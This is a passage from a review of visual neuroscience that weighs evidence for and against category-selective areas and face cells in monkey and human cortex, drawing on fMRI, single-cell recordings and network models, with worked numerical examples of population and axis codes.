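Physiologists already disagreed about what proportion of cells in monkey V4 are colour-selective. In 1982, *Is there a high concentration of color-selective cells in area V4* reported that only about 20 per cent of 174 recorded cells were colour-selective, a share not significantly different from that in V2. According to *Integration of color, orientation, and size functional domains in the ventral pathway*, estimates for V4 have varied widely because experimenters used different stimuli and criteria and took small samples from an area where colour cells are unevenly spread. Similar problems affected counts of face cells.

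Desimone and colleagues suggested in 1985 that V4 handles both colour and form. Zeki acknowledged that V4 contains cells selective for the orientation of edges. But he replied that V1 and V2 keep information about wavelength and orientation separate, and that the orientation-selective cells in V4 often have large surrounds, which are sometimes sensitive to wavelength. He also objected in principle that every shape has some colour and every patch of colour has some shape. That objection seems to apply equally to the claim that V4 registers colour independently of form.

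In *Search for Color 'Center(s)' in Macaque Visual Cortex*, Tootell, Nelissen and colleagues (2004) tested responses to colour across the whole visual cortex. Three macaques watched gratings that varied in colour (red and blue) and gratings that varied only in luminance. The team injected a differently labelled form of radioactive glucose for each type of grating, then measured how much of each label the cells had taken up in slices of flattened cortex. This method gives far finer detail than PET. Because macaques and people differ in their sensitivity to red and blue, the team measured separately for each animal the balance of red and blue that gave equal luminance.

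Much of the cortex responded about equally to both gratings. Many visual areas contained small columns with a preference for colour, and V4 did not stand out among them. The preference was stronger in areas further forward and lower down, both in and near the back of IT cortex and towards its front.

The reported location of the human colour area has also changed. *The position and topography of the human colour centre* repeated the Mondrian comparison using fMRI in 12 people. It found a colour area on the fusiform gyrus in all of them but nothing on the lingual gyrus, where the PET scans had placed part of it. The paper still called the area V4, but Tootell and colleagues cite several groups who think it is a different area, further forward than V4. The finding that a region there responds more to colour than to grey has held up well, but the monkey cells that originally suggested such a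 region may not be its counterparts.

Zeki has defended specialisation against the more general objection that each area also responds to depth and attention. He argues that because all visual areas respond to both, neither defines the function of any one area. This is a reasonable way to define an area's speciality, but a weak one, because an area can differ from its neighbours in one respect while most of its activity relates to properties they all respond to.

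### Faces, places, bodies and words

The most influential category area is the fusiform face area. *The Fusiform Face Area* (Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun, 1997) used fMRI to compare people's responses to photographs of faces and of assorted common objects. In 12 of 15 people, part of the fusiform gyrus responded significantly more to faces.

A single subtraction of this kind leaves many explanations open, because faces differ from assorted objects in shape, in being alive and in how closely people attend to them. The team therefore marked the area separately in each person and ran new comparisons inside it. In five people, the area responded more to intact two-tone faces than to scrambled versions of the same images, which is evidence against an explanation based on simple brightness or contrast. It also responded more to faces than to houses, even though the houses, like the faces, were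 all of one kind. In another five people, it responded more to faces with the hair hidden than to hands, which is evidence against a general response to human body parts. The preference remained when people had to say whether each picture matched the one before, which required attention to hands as well as faces.

The method has since become standard. A short "localiser" scan finds the area in each person, and the main experiment then uses different pictures. Other researchers used similar comparisons to identify the parahippocampal place area, which responds most strongly to scenes and buildings; the extrastriate body area, to bodies and their parts; and the visual word form area, to written words. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so a region specifically for it is very unlikely to have evolved, and learning to read must at least partly shape the word area.

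All these experiments tested categories that researchers had chosen in advance, so they could not show whether faces, places, bodies and words are the main divisions of the visual cortex or only the first ones tried.

### An unexpected response to food

To find out, Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher (2022), in *A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex*, used a public set of fMRI recordings from eight people, each of whom had seen between about 5,000 and 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes. They arranged the data as a table with a row for each picture and a column for each voxel, and approximated it as the product of two smaller tables:

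response of voxel v to picture i ≈ Σₖ Rᵢₖ Wₖᵥ

Here Rᵢₖ is the response of component k to picture i, and Wₖᵥ is the weight of that component in voxel v. None of these numbers can be negative. The algorithm received no information about what the pictures showed or where the voxels were. Ideally, each component would correspond to a distinct population of neurons, even if several populations shared a voxel.

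The method gave about 20 components per person, and five were consistent across people. Four matched the known categories of scenes, faces, text and bodies. The fifth responded to food, including foods as different as pizza and broccoli. The team first found the five components in four participants, then publicly registered their predictions and confirmed them in the other four.

Photographs of food tend to have warm colours, rounded shapes and rich textures, so the component might have been responding to these. The team asked volunteers to rate how prominent food was in each picture, and the ratings correlated with the component's response at 0.58 even after correcting statistically for measures of colour, curvature and texture. With the effect of food removed, the best colour measure correlated at only 0.16. In every participant, food in cool colours also produced a larger response than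 other things in warm colours. To control for shape and layout, the team paired each food picture with a non-food picture that had similar features in similar places, as measured by activity in a late layer of AlexNet. Food still produced a larger response than the matched pictures.

For some of the controls, the team trained a model based on the image network CLIP to predict the component's response, and ran it on 1.2 million new photographs. The 1,000 photographs with the highest predicted response all contained food, and this was also true when the photographs were in greyscale. But CLIP was trained on pictures paired with captions, and may well represent food as a category, regardless of colour. The greyscale result could therefore reflect how CLIP represents food as much as how the brain does. The comparisons of measured brain responses do not have this weakness, and are probably enough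 to rule out colour or shape alone as the explanation.

### Category areas or behavioural dimensions

Researchers now agree on what many visual areas respond to, but not on how to describe those areas. One side holds that they specialise in categories. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* (Khosla and Wehbe, 2026) provides some of the best recent evidence for this view, and also some evidence against it.

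Khosla and Wehbe trained networks from random starting weights, without category labels, to predict from a photograph how strongly each voxel in a brain area would respond. After training, each voxel had its own unit, which marked the parts of any new picture that the voxel should respond to. They compared these marks with human labels for more than a thousand kinds of things, textures and colours. They scored each match as the area where the two overlapped divided by the total area they covered together.

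The model of the fusiform face area best matched heads (faces had no label of their own), with a median score of 0.125. The median for head-matching units in an AlexNet trained to classify objects was 0.08. The model of the word area best matched signboards, and the model of the body area best matched people. Another model, of the whole pathway, revealed many voxels for faces, bodies, text and food but none for thousands of other concepts. That is hard to explain if the known areas only reflect what researchers chose to test.

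Khosla and Wehbe call a unit a detector if it scores above 0.04. If the marked region and the head are equal in area, a score of 0.125 means that only 22 per cent of each lies inside the other. A unit can score low because it gets the outline of a head wrong or because it responds to something else, so a low score does not prove that the unit is unselective. But it does not show that the unit is a detector in the strict sense either.

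The team then removed every picture containing a person from the training set and retrained the networks. The median score for heads fell from about 0.13 to 0.08, but 1,935 voxels still matched heads best, compared with 2,192 before. A network trained without faces could therefore predict that these voxels would respond to faces, using only the voxels' responses to other things. Khosla and Wehbe conclude that the area responds to general visual patterns that are abundant in faces, and that it has no machinery exclusive to faces.

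This may go too far. The network was shown no faces, but it learned from the brain responses of people who had seen faces all their lives. A region that had specialised for faces would presumably also respond a little to a clock or a round window, and a network could learn the region's preference from such responses. The experiment shows that the preference extends smoothly to things that are not faces, but not why the region has it.

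On the other side, Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex*, accept that the standard results are robust but would drop categories as the basic description. They argue that if faces, places and tools have their own regions because they matter for behaviour, as the usual explanation holds, then the cortex should be organised around behaviour directly. But what matters for a given action is visually diverse and changes with one's goal. A jogger who wants to get past a woman walking a dog needs to know about her gaze, the leash, the wet grass and the distance to the trees. On the category account, different regions would process these, and only the last two would count as information for navigation.

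They also think that comparing only a few conditions exaggerates the divisions. In data from three people, the fusiform face area responded much more to nine face-related concepts than to nine objects. But when they ranked its average responses to all 720 concepts, the values formed a single skewed distribution, with no separate group for faces. This is a fair warning about experiments that compare only two conditions. However, nine concepts are only 1.25 per cent of 720, so even a real second group would make a very small bump in the distribution.

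Contier, Baker and Hebart (2023), in *Distributed representations of behaviorally-relevant object dimensions in the human visual system*, offer an alternative based on 66 dimensions, such as how animal-related, round, or thin and flat an object is. A model derived these dimensions, which explain which objects people find similar, from 4.7 million judgements in which people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. Contier and colleagues then predicted each voxel's response to 8,740 pictures as a weighted sum of the 66 values, again in three people.

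The dimensions predicted responses throughout the visual cortex, and did so better than categories. In most regions, voxels had substantial weights on many dimensions, but in the known category areas only a few dimensions mattered. Contier and colleagues therefore treat category selectivity as a special case of a more general kind of tuning. However, some of the dimensions are "head-related", "body-part related" and "food-related", so they partly duplicate the categories. A model based only on category labels also predicts the same response to every picture in a category, so a graded model should usually predict responses better, whatever the area's function.

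The two descriptions are both about regions, not single cells, and they are more alike than the debate suggests. In both, a region can respond far more to faces than to most things, and its responses to other things are graded. They differ on whether the strongest response shows what the region is for, which can't be settled from maps of responses alone.

### Many possible cells behind one voxel

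Suppose a voxel contains 100,000 neurons and the fMRI signal follows their average firing rate, which is 10.5 spikes per second for faces and 9.5 for objects. (The real signal probably also reflects the input to the cells, which makes it even harder to interpret.) At least three quite different populations of neurons would give these averages.

| Neurons in the voxel | Rate for faces | Rate for objects | Selectivity index of each cell |
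|---|---|---|---|
| **A few specialists:** 5,000 cells | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| with 95,000 indifferent cells | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **A slight bias everywhere:** 100,000 cells | 10.5 | 9.5 | 0.05 |
| **Opposed preferences:** 60,000 cells | 12.5 | 7.5 | 0.25 |
| with 40,000 cells | 7.5 | 12.5 | −0.25 |

In the first case, for example, the average for faces is 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.5, and for objects it is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. The scanner would return the same two numbers for a voxel with 5,000 cells that respond only to faces, one with no strongly selective cells, and one in which 40% of cells prefer objects. If the groups preferring faces and objects were equal in size, the subtraction would give zero, even though every cell had a preference.

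Khosla and colleagues designed their factorisation partly to separate such mixtures. It can do so when populations occur in different proportions in different voxels. If the proportions are the same everywhere, the populations' contributions always rise and fall together, and no factorisation of averages can separate them. Even a cleanly separated food component could come from a few cells that respond only to food or from many that slightly prefer it.

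A large difference between conditions is more informative. Suppose the cells fired an average of 20 spikes for faces and 2 for objects. Cells that fire less than twice as much for faces as for objects could contribute at most 2 spikes to the object average, and so less than 4 to the face average. Over 80 per cent of the response to faces would therefore come from cells with an index of at least one third. But this calculation only works for firing rates measured from zero. A scanner measures changes from a baseline at which the cells are already firing, so the ratio of two fMRI responses doesn't give the ratio of the underlying rates.

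Distinguishing these cases requires recording from individual cells with electrodes. Tsao and colleagues recorded from a patch that fMRI had identified in monkeys and found that nearly every responsive cell preferred faces. That result justified using scans to choose where to record, but the same may not be true of the food, word or colour areas in people.

Inferences about artificial networks are weaker still. The units in Khosla and Wehbe's models stand for voxels, so a unit that matches heads describes the combined activity of a patch of cortex. In a network trained to recognise objects, the nearest equivalent of a voxel is the average of a large group of units, and a group that responds more to faces could have any of the compositions in the table. However, an experimenter can read the output of every unit for every picture, so there is no need to infer individual responses from the average.

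## Codes carried by many cells together

Desimone and colleagues thought that the brain represents most objects by the pattern of activity across many cells, which neuroscientists call a population code. Such a code can identify a category reliably even when each cell's activity alone is a poor indicator of it.

Take cells that only just meet the lowest threshold for face-selectivity mentioned so far, a d′ of 0.2. An observer watching one such cell would recognise about 54 per cent of faces. Now add up the responses of N of them. The gap between the average totals for faces and for objects grows in proportion to N. The spread of the total, if the cells vary independently, grows only in proportion to √N. So

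d′ of the sum = √N × d′ of one cell

With 100 cells, d′ is 2 and the observer would recognise 84 per cent of faces. With 400 cells, d′ is 4 and the observer would recognise 98 per cent. The cells' summed response is nearly a face detector, although no single cell comes close to being one.

Real cells share some of their random variation, which limits the gain from summing them. If the variation of every pair of cells has a correlation of 0.1, the d′ of the sum can't exceed 0.2 / √0.1 = 0.63, or about 62 per cent of faces classified correctly, however many cells contribute. Using cells with opposite preferences partly overcomes this limit, because subtracting one group's total from the other's cancels the variation they share.

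### Telling categories apart without the voxels that prefer them

In *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001) used fMRI to scan six people as they viewed pictures of faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes and bottles, as well as meaningless images. The team kept the voxels on the underside of the temporal lobe whose responses differed between categories, and divided each person's scans into odd and even runs. To tell chairs from shoes, they checked whether the pattern of responses across these voxels for chairs in the even runs correlated more strongly with the odd-run pattern for chairs than with the odd-run pattern for shoes. This method was correct in 96 per cent of such comparisons, where guessing would be correct in 50 per cent.

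Haxby and colleagues then left out every voxel that responded most to either of the two categories in the comparison. Accuracy fell only to 94 per cent. When they also left out the neighbouring voxels, in case the signal had spread, accuracy was 92 per cent, even though this removed more than half of the voxels on average. Weak responses therefore carry information about the category. They compared this to colour vision, in which small responses in yellow-blue neurons determine whether a strong red looks closer to orange or to violet.

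The patterns also carried over from photographs to line drawings of the same categories, so they did not depend on brightness or contrast alone. Even in the voxels that responded most to faces, the pattern identified the category in 83 per cent of comparisons, though for shoes the result was not reliably better than chance. The team concluded that the fusiform face area is part of a wider representation of all objects and is not dedicated to faces.

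Those who hold that the area is specialised did not dispute the basic finding. In 2002 Spiridon and Kanwisher repeated much of the analysis and also found that removing the face-selective voxels made little difference. They then tested the 30 voxels most selective for each category. The face voxels distinguished faces from other things better than they distinguished other things from each other. No other set, such as the shoe voxels, had this advantage for its own category. Spiridon and Kanwisher took this as evidence of specialised processing for faces.

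In *What Evidence Supports Special Processing for Faces?*, Cowell and Cottrell (2013) tested that inference by training 100 artificial networks on six of Haxby's categories, with 40 pictures of each. The main layer of each network was a grid in which neighbouring units learned similar weights, and no part of it was designed for faces. The networks reproduced both sets of findings. Accuracy was 85 per cent with or without the units that preferred the categories in the comparison. The 30 units most selective for faces did best with faces, while the 30 most selective for chairs did better with houses (85 per cent) than with chairs (77 per cent). The advantage for faces can therefore arise without any special mechanism, perhaps because photographs of faces resemble one another more than photographs of chairs do. Ordinary training did produce clusters of units that responded most to faces.

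A more basic objection is that the brain may not use the information an experimenter can extract from a pattern. A good enough classifier could tell faces from houses using the activity of cells in the retina. *Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses* makes the related point that successfully decoding which individual's face someone is seeing shows that the information is present, but not how it is represented. Each voxel also pools the activity of many cells, and Haxby and colleagues acknowledged that sites responding only to faces might lie between less selective ones.

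### A single axis for each cell

Electrodes can show what each cell contributes to the pattern. According to Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, the firing rate of a cell in a monkey face patch depends on where a face falls along one direction in a space of facial features. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, a later study of familiar faces, gives the model as

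r = **c** · **f** + c₀

Here r is the cell's response, **f** is a list of numbers describing the face, **c** is the list of the cell's weights for those numbers, and c₀ is a constant. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. The weights define the cell's preferred axis, the direction in which its response rises fastest.

To build the space, Chang and Tsao marked 58 points on each of 200 photographs of faces. The positions of the points gave each face's shape. They then warped every photograph until its points matched the average positions, which left only the face's appearance, such as skin texture and colouring. From each set of measurements, they took the 25 combinations that varied most between people, which gave 50 dimensions. Most dimensions affect several parts of the face. The first shape dimension, for instance, changes the hairline, the width of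 the face and the height of the eyes.

The experimenters sampled 2,000 faces at random from this space, showed them to two monkeys and recorded from 205 cells, 106 in the middle face patches and 99 in a patch further forward, called AM. Cells in the middle patches responded mostly to shape, and cells in AM responded mostly to appearance. The average cell was tuned to about six of the 50 dimensions.

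A reduced case with two features and two cells shows how the code works. Let c₀ be 10 for both cells.

| Face | Features | Cell with weights (3, 1) | Cell with weights (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 16 | 12 |
| B | (1, 3) | 16 | 8 |
| C | (0, 6) | 16 | 4 |

The cell with weights (3, 1) responds equally to all three faces because they differ only in the direction perpendicular to its axis. But its rate and the other cell's rate together give two equations in two unknowns, with only one solution, so the pair identifies the face.

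Chang and Tsao used linear regression to predict 50 features of each face from the cells' noisy responses. They fitted the regression on 1,999 faces, predicted the features of the one remaining face, and turned the prediction into a picture. The reconstructions look strikingly like the faces the monkeys saw. Using the predicted features, the experimenters picked the right face out of 40 about 75 per cent of the time, against 2.5 per cent for guessing. However, they had recorded the cells one after another, so the analysis could not account for variation that cells share when they fire together.

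### Different faces, same response

Some cells in AM respond to only a few people, whichever way the head is turned. Under the axis model, a face can change greatly at right angles to a cell's axis without changing the cell's response. Researchers had previously supposed that each of these cells stores a particular face, or exemplar, and responds less as a new face differs more from it in any direction.

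Chang and Tsao tested this directly. They worked out a cell's axis while still recording from it, then generated 144 faces that varied along the axis and along a direction at right angles to it. In 22 cells, the variation in response along the second direction was on average 8.5 per cent of the variation along the axis. Faces that differed only in the second direction produced almost identical responses, even when they looked drastically different. In a separate test on 32 cells, the axis model explained 57 per cent of the variation in responses to new faces and the exemplar model explained 42 per cent. Because of noise, the most a model could explain was about 71 per cent.

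The cells that seemed selective for a few people actually responded only to faces near the far end of their axes. Such a cell may fire to several people who look nothing alike because their faces share a position on its axis and differ in everything else.

Rossion and Taubert (2017), in *Commentary: The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, object that nobody had seriously proposed one cell per face, and that Rolls and others had suggested population codes for individual faces long before. They are right about the history, but the exemplar model that Chang and Tsao tested predicts graded responses to many faces, unlike a grandmother cell. It was a serious rival that the data could have supported.

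The result is also narrower than the publicity suggested. Chang and Tsao recorded only from cells already shown to be face-selective, and built their model entirely from responses to faces. They found no detectors for individual people, but this is not evidence against cells that specialise in faces as a class. The axes are also not necessarily fixed, since Shi and colleagues found that they change within tens of milliseconds.

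Chang and Tsao got a similar result from a small convolutional network that they trained to recognise 500 people from different angles. The axis model explained 80 per cent of the variation in the responses of the network's final-layer units, and the exemplar model explained 67.5 per cent. Training a network to tell individuals apart therefore doesn't necessarily produce a unit for each individual.

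### A map of objects

In 2020 Pinglei Bao, Tsao and colleagues extended the axis model from faces to objects. Objects have no common set of landmarks, so the team took features from AlexNet, a network trained to classify photographs. They reduced the activity of a late layer to a few dimensions. The two most important ran roughly from animate to inanimate and from stubby to spiky.

Cells in monkey IT cortex responded according to an object's position along a preferred axis. Cells with similar axes lay close together in patches, which formed four networks, one for each combination of stubby or spiky and animate or inanimate. The face patches belonged to the stubby, animate network and the body patches to the spiky, animate one. The two inanimate networks included parts of IT cortex that had no previously known speciality.

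On this account, a face patch is one region of a continuous map, which would explain why round objects such as clocks and apples produce small responses there. The account doesn't specify how steeply responses fall as objects become less like faces, so a cell could follow an axis in object space and still respond to little except faces in practice. Graded tuning along an axis also occurs earlier in the visual pathway. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes cells in V4 whose responses rise steadily from the images that excite them least to those that excite them most.

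### From features to people in the human brain

Concept cells in the human medial temporal lobe seem to use a very different code, since they respond to a person however that person appears. In *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for a link between the two codes. In their main experiment, 12 patients with implanted electrodes saw 500 photographs of 50 celebrities. Of the 1,577 cells in the amygdala and hippocampus that fired often enough to analyse, 155 met the team's criteria for responding more to some celebrities than to others. Of these, 53 responded to one person and 102 to several.

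The first criterion was a statistical test with a 5 per cent threshold, which about 79 of the 1,577 cells would pass by chance. The excess over that number is far too large to be due to chance, but up to half of the 155 cells might be false positives.

Earlier studies had found that when a cell responds to several people, those people are often connected in meaning, like Bill and Hillary Clinton. Cao and colleagues asked whether they also look alike. They ran the photographs through a network trained to recognise faces and arranged them on a two-dimensional map, with similar faces close together. For 42 of the 102 cells, all the people a cell responded to fell within a single region of the map. In a comparison of 62 cells, the responses of 16 followed only visual similarity, 6 only connections in meaning, 21 both and 19 neither.

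The cells that followed visual similarity became selective about 264 milliseconds after the picture appeared, those that followed meaning at 387 and those that responded to one person at 438. Cao and colleagues therefore propose that cells in the visual cortex first measure a face along axes, cells in the medial temporal lobe then respond to a region of face space, and cells for particular people build on these. A cell could respond to a limited region by firing only when several axis cells were all sufficiently active. The timing fits the proposal, but nobody has traced the connections, and the evidence for axis cells comes mostly from monkeys.

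The regions predicted responses to new faces, but the effect was small. In 26 cells, strangers' faces that fell inside a cell's region produced a response about a fifth of a standard deviation stronger than other strangers' faces did. Few cells fitted an axis code. If the proposed sequence is right, the brain uses a population code at one stage and fairly specialised cells at a later one, so evidence for either doesn't rule out the other.

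### Why mixed cells can be useful

A cell has mixed selectivity if it is tuned to several unrelated properties, such as an object's shape and colour. This can make processing at the next stage easier, even though it can look like poor specialisation.

Suppose a monkey must press a lever for a red face or a grey house, and do nothing for a grey face or a red house. One cell signals x = 1 for a face and 0 for a house. Another signals y = 1 for red and 0 for grey. A simple readout multiplies each signal by a weight, adds a constant b, and presses the lever if the total is positive:

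total = w₁x + w₂y + b

No choice of weights works, because the totals for the red face and the grey house add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, which must be positive, but the totals for the grey face and the red house add up to the same quantity, which must be negative.

Adding a cell z that fires only for red faces lets the same kind of readout succeed. The total 1 − 2x − 2y + 4z is +1 for the red face and the grey house and −1 for the other two. The new cell has to mix x and y nonlinearly, because the readout can already add them.

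Chang and Tsao cite a 2013 argument by Rigotti and colleagues that complex tasks need nonlinear mixing of this kind, because it gives a simple readout more dimensions to use. They reply that faces already vary in many dimensions. In their simulations, a simple network had to identify one of 200 faces from either axis units or exemplar units, which mix features nonlinearly. The exemplar units did better when faces varied in only a few dimensions, but above six dimensions the two did about equally well. With only ten units, or with a lot of noise, the axis units did better from about four dimensions up.

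Whether a cell counts as mixed depends on which properties are considered. Cell z is mixed with respect to "face" and "red", but it is also a perfect detector of red faces.

### Turning the axes

Linear mixing adds nothing to a simple readout, but it takes nothing away either. Suppose one unit signals "face" and another signals "red", and plot their outputs as the two coordinates of a point. Then turn both axes by 45 degrees, which gives two new units:

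u = (face + red) / √2
v = (red − face) / √2

| Picture | "Face" unit | "Red" unit | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red face | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Grey face | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Red house | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Grey house | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(A firing rate can't be negative, but adding a constant resting rate to v would solve that without changing anything else.)

The distance between any two pictures is the same as before. The grey face and the red house, for example, are 1.41 apart in both versions. A readout can also recover the original signals exactly, since (u − v) / √2 gives "face" and (u + v) / √2 gives "red". The same holds for any number of units. If Q is a rotation, **x** and **y** are two patterns of activity and **w** is a set of readout weights, then

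|Q**x** − Q**y**| = |**x** − **y**| and (Q**w**) · (Q**x**) = **w** · **x**

The selectivity of the single units, however, has changed. The "face" unit had a selectivity index of 1 for faces and 0 for red. Unit u's average response is 1.06 to faces and 0.35 to houses, which gives it an index of 0.5 for faces, and its index for red is also 0.5. By the usual cut-off of one third, it would count as both face-selective and red-selective.

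Chang and Tsao's regression would reconstruct the same pictures from a rotated version of the 205 responses. The evidence that each cell has an axis would also remain, because adding the responses of two axis cells with weights **c**₁ and **c**₂ gives the response of another axis cell, with weights **c**₁ + **c**₂. But a rotation that mixed cells from different patches would remove the division of labour between the patches, because it would spread information about shape and appearance across all the cells.

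Accurate decoding from a population can't show whether single units specialise. Telling units that respond to one feature from units that respond to a mixture requires examining them one by one or using measures that change when the axes of the activity space are rotated. A population code isn't evidence against specialisation either. In the middle face patch, nearly every responsive cell prefers faces, but many of those cells are needed to identify which face the monkey is looking at.

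## Whether face cells are specific to faces

A cell in a face patch responds strongly to faces and weakly to clocks and apples. Some neuroscientists think such a cell belongs to machinery the brain uses only for faces. Others think it responds to features that are present in all objects to some degree but happen to be especially strong in faces.

### Two views of the same cell

The face-specific view began with observations of how people perceive faces. People tell one nose or pair of eyes from another most easily when it is part of a whole, upright face. Viewers notice at once if the eyes in an upright portrait have been turned upside down, but they often miss the change when the whole portrait is inverted. Shi and colleagues recount that such effects led to the idea of a gate, in which the brain first decides whether an image is a face and, only if it is, measures the features in detail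 using mechanisms dedicated to faces.

On the general view, face cells have no gate and use the same axis whatever the monkey is looking at. *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space* contrasts the idea of independent modules with the hypothesis that selectivity for faces and selectivity for scenes are different parts of one feature space, which serves to distinguish all kinds of objects. A face cell is then an ordinary IT cortex cell whose preferred axis points towards the region of that space where faces lie.

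If the code is general, the axis worked out from a cell's responses to objects alone should match the one worked out from its responses to faces alone. If the code is specific to faces, responses to faces should reveal an axis that responses to objects do not.

### Predicting a preference for faces from responses to objects

Researchers had studied face cells almost exclusively with faces because they thought the cells process faces. In *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) instead recorded how cells in and around the face patches of macaques responded to hundreds of objects. The responses were graded, and the team could use them to predict how strongly each cell preferred faces.

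An example with one feature shows how this could work. Suppose a brick scores 0.1 on the feature, a hat 0.5, an apple 0.7 and a face 1. One cell fires 2 spikes per second to the brick, 6 to the hat and 8 to the apple. Its rate rises by 10 for each unit of the feature, so it should fire 11 to the face. Another cell fires 5 to all three objects and should also fire 5 to the face. The cells' responses to objects alone therefore predict that the first cell will prefer faces and the second will not.

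Vinken and colleagues could predict face cells' preference for faces from the information in deep networks trained on objects in general, but not from colour or basic properties of shape. They concluded that category-selective cells are "best understood by their tuning directions in a domain-general object space".

This is strong evidence that a cell's responses to objects and its preference for faces have a common source. But everyday photographs include many faces, so a network trained on them may have features shaped by faces, even if "face" was not one of its labels. The result also concerns only a cell's average preference for faces over objects. The axis measured with objects could predict that preference, while the cell's responses to individual faces differ along another axis.

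### Strong responses to pictures that do not look like faces

The weak responses to clocks and apples are only weak evidence against the view that face cells are specific to faces, because any real detector responds a little to some things that resemble its target. A picture that drove face cells as strongly as a face does, without looking like one, would be stronger evidence. In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) searched for such pictures with an algorithm called XDream.

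XDream starts with images of noise, which a neural network generates from lists of numbers. A monkey looks at them while an electrode records from a cell. The algorithm keeps the images that produced the highest firing rates, combines and alters them, and shows the monkey the next generation. The method doesn't require a theory of what the cell prefers, and the images don't have to resemble real objects.

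Bardon and colleagues analysed 39 images evolved for cells (or small groups of cells) with a selectivity index for faces above 0.5, and 47 evolved for cells that responded more to other things. The face cells responded about as strongly to the evolved images as to photographs of faces, and sometimes more strongly. One cell fired 26 spikes per second above its resting rate in response to human faces, and 64 above it in response to the image evolved for it.

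The team then asked people recruited online what they saw. In two of the six experiments, participants said whether the image contained a face and rated how face-like it was from 1 to 5. XDream cannot produce realistic photographs, so the team also tested photographs redrawn with the same image generator.

| Images | "Yes, there is a face" | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
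| Photographs of faces, redrawn by the generator | 84% | 3.1 |
| Evolved for face cells | 19% | 1.6 |
| Evolved for other cells | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other objects | 5% | 1.2 |

The generator's style therefore does not explain why people saw so few faces. Still, when people had to choose one of five categories, including "face", they chose "face" for 44 per cent of the images evolved for face cells and 27 per cent of those evolved for other cells. Face cells also tended to fire more to natural photographs that people rated as more face-like, even among photographs of non-face objects. Bardon and colleagues concluded that the cells respond to visual features that usually accompany faces, and not to faces as a semantic category.

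They acknowledged that they had compared monkeys' cells with people's judgements. This matters because the word people used most often for the images evolved for face cells was "monkey", and a macaque might see a face where a person does not. But people rated photographs of monkey faces at least 3, well above the evolved images, so the evolved images were not simply good pictures of monkeys.

It is less clear that the result counts against calling the cells detectors. An algorithm that searches a vast range of artificial images for the highest response will probably find images that trigger false alarms in any detector. A detector's hit and false-alarm rates depend on the images it has to sort, so if a monkey never sees anything like the evolved images, they add no false alarms in its life. Bardon and colleagues themselves say that the cells may well serve to detect faces, and that only experiments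 that interfere with the cells could test this.

### Parts and layout

Some natural photographs can also show the features of a face without a face. People see faces in some electrical sockets, handbags and slices of toast, an illusion called pareidolia. The illusion depends on layout, with two spots above something like a mouth. In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024) tested whether face cells' responses depend on this layout too.

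Researchers recorded from 371 sites in the central and anterior parts of the inferior temporal cortex in eight monkeys. Each site picked up the activity of several cells. The monkeys saw 100 photographs of objects with illusory faces and 100 of the same kinds of object without them. Sites that preferred real faces also tended to prefer illusory ones. But how easily people saw a face in a picture explained only about 0 to 2 per cent of the variation in these sites' responses to the illusory faces.

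The team then cut each picture into quarters and shuffled the quarters. On a scale from 0 to 10, people's average rating of how easily they could see a face fell from 7.2 to 1.8. The cells' preference for illusory faces over matched objects also fell, from a d′ of 0.29 to 0.12 at the face-selective sites in central IT cortex and from 0.53 to 0.22 at those further forward.

That is a loss of more than half, but the change in layout may not explain all of it, because shuffling also moves the parts and creates new edges. So the team showed the quarters one at a time in their original places and added up the responses. The preference was 78 per cent as large as for the whole picture in central IT cortex and 63 per cent as large further forward. The quarters containing the "eyes" were enough on their own to produce 75 and 78 per cent. For people, who no longer saw an isolated egg yolk as an eye,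 the same quarters produced only 15.5 per cent of the original effect.

Shuffling also reduced the preference for illusory faces at sites that did not prefer real faces, so at least some of the loss was unrelated to facial layout. Layout may still account for a fifth to a third of the cells' preference, which is less than the parts contribute. Sharma and colleagues also used the same kind of network model as Vinken and colleagues to predict a site's preference for illusory faces from its responses to objects without real or illusory faces. The correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.71 in central IT cortex and 0.76 further forward.

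Monkeys may not see illusory faces at all, in which case the difference between the cells and the ratings could be a difference between species. Monkeys look at pictures of face-like objects longer than at other objects, but this could be because they like to look at small round things. *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* reports recordings from electrodes implanted in people. Most electrodes that responded to face-like objects also responded to real faces, though the objects produced much smaller signals. This result is compatible with either explanation, because it doesn't separate the effect of the parts from the effect of their layout.

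*Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* supports the same conclusion, using realistic pictures in which researchers exchanged the eyes, mouths, heads and bodies of different monkeys. Cells in two anterior patches responded mainly to individual features and hardly at all to particular combinations of them. Researchers originally argued for specialised machinery because faces are perceived as wholes, but many of the cells thought to provide that machinery seem to respond to parts.

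### Responses to where a face ought to be

Another experiment led to almost the opposite conclusion about what drives the cells. In *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone reported how face cells respond to whole scenes. Two monkeys looked at a fixed spot while large photographs appeared in different positions, so a different part of the scene fell within the cells' small receptive fields each time. The team used the responses to map which parts of each scene excited the cells.

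In ordinary scenes, the maps highlighted the faces. But cells in the middle face patches also responded to the location of a face hidden by a box, mask, basket or paper bag. To test whether the body was responsible, the team pasted the same object into a picture twice, once above a body and once elsewhere. The cells responded more to the object above the body. A body made no difference when the object was a real face, perhaps because the response was already as strong as it could be.

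To test whether the cells were just responding to a body below their usual receptive fields, the team showed headless bodies at eight angles. The cells responded most when the missing head would have been in the receptive field, even if the body was above or beside it.

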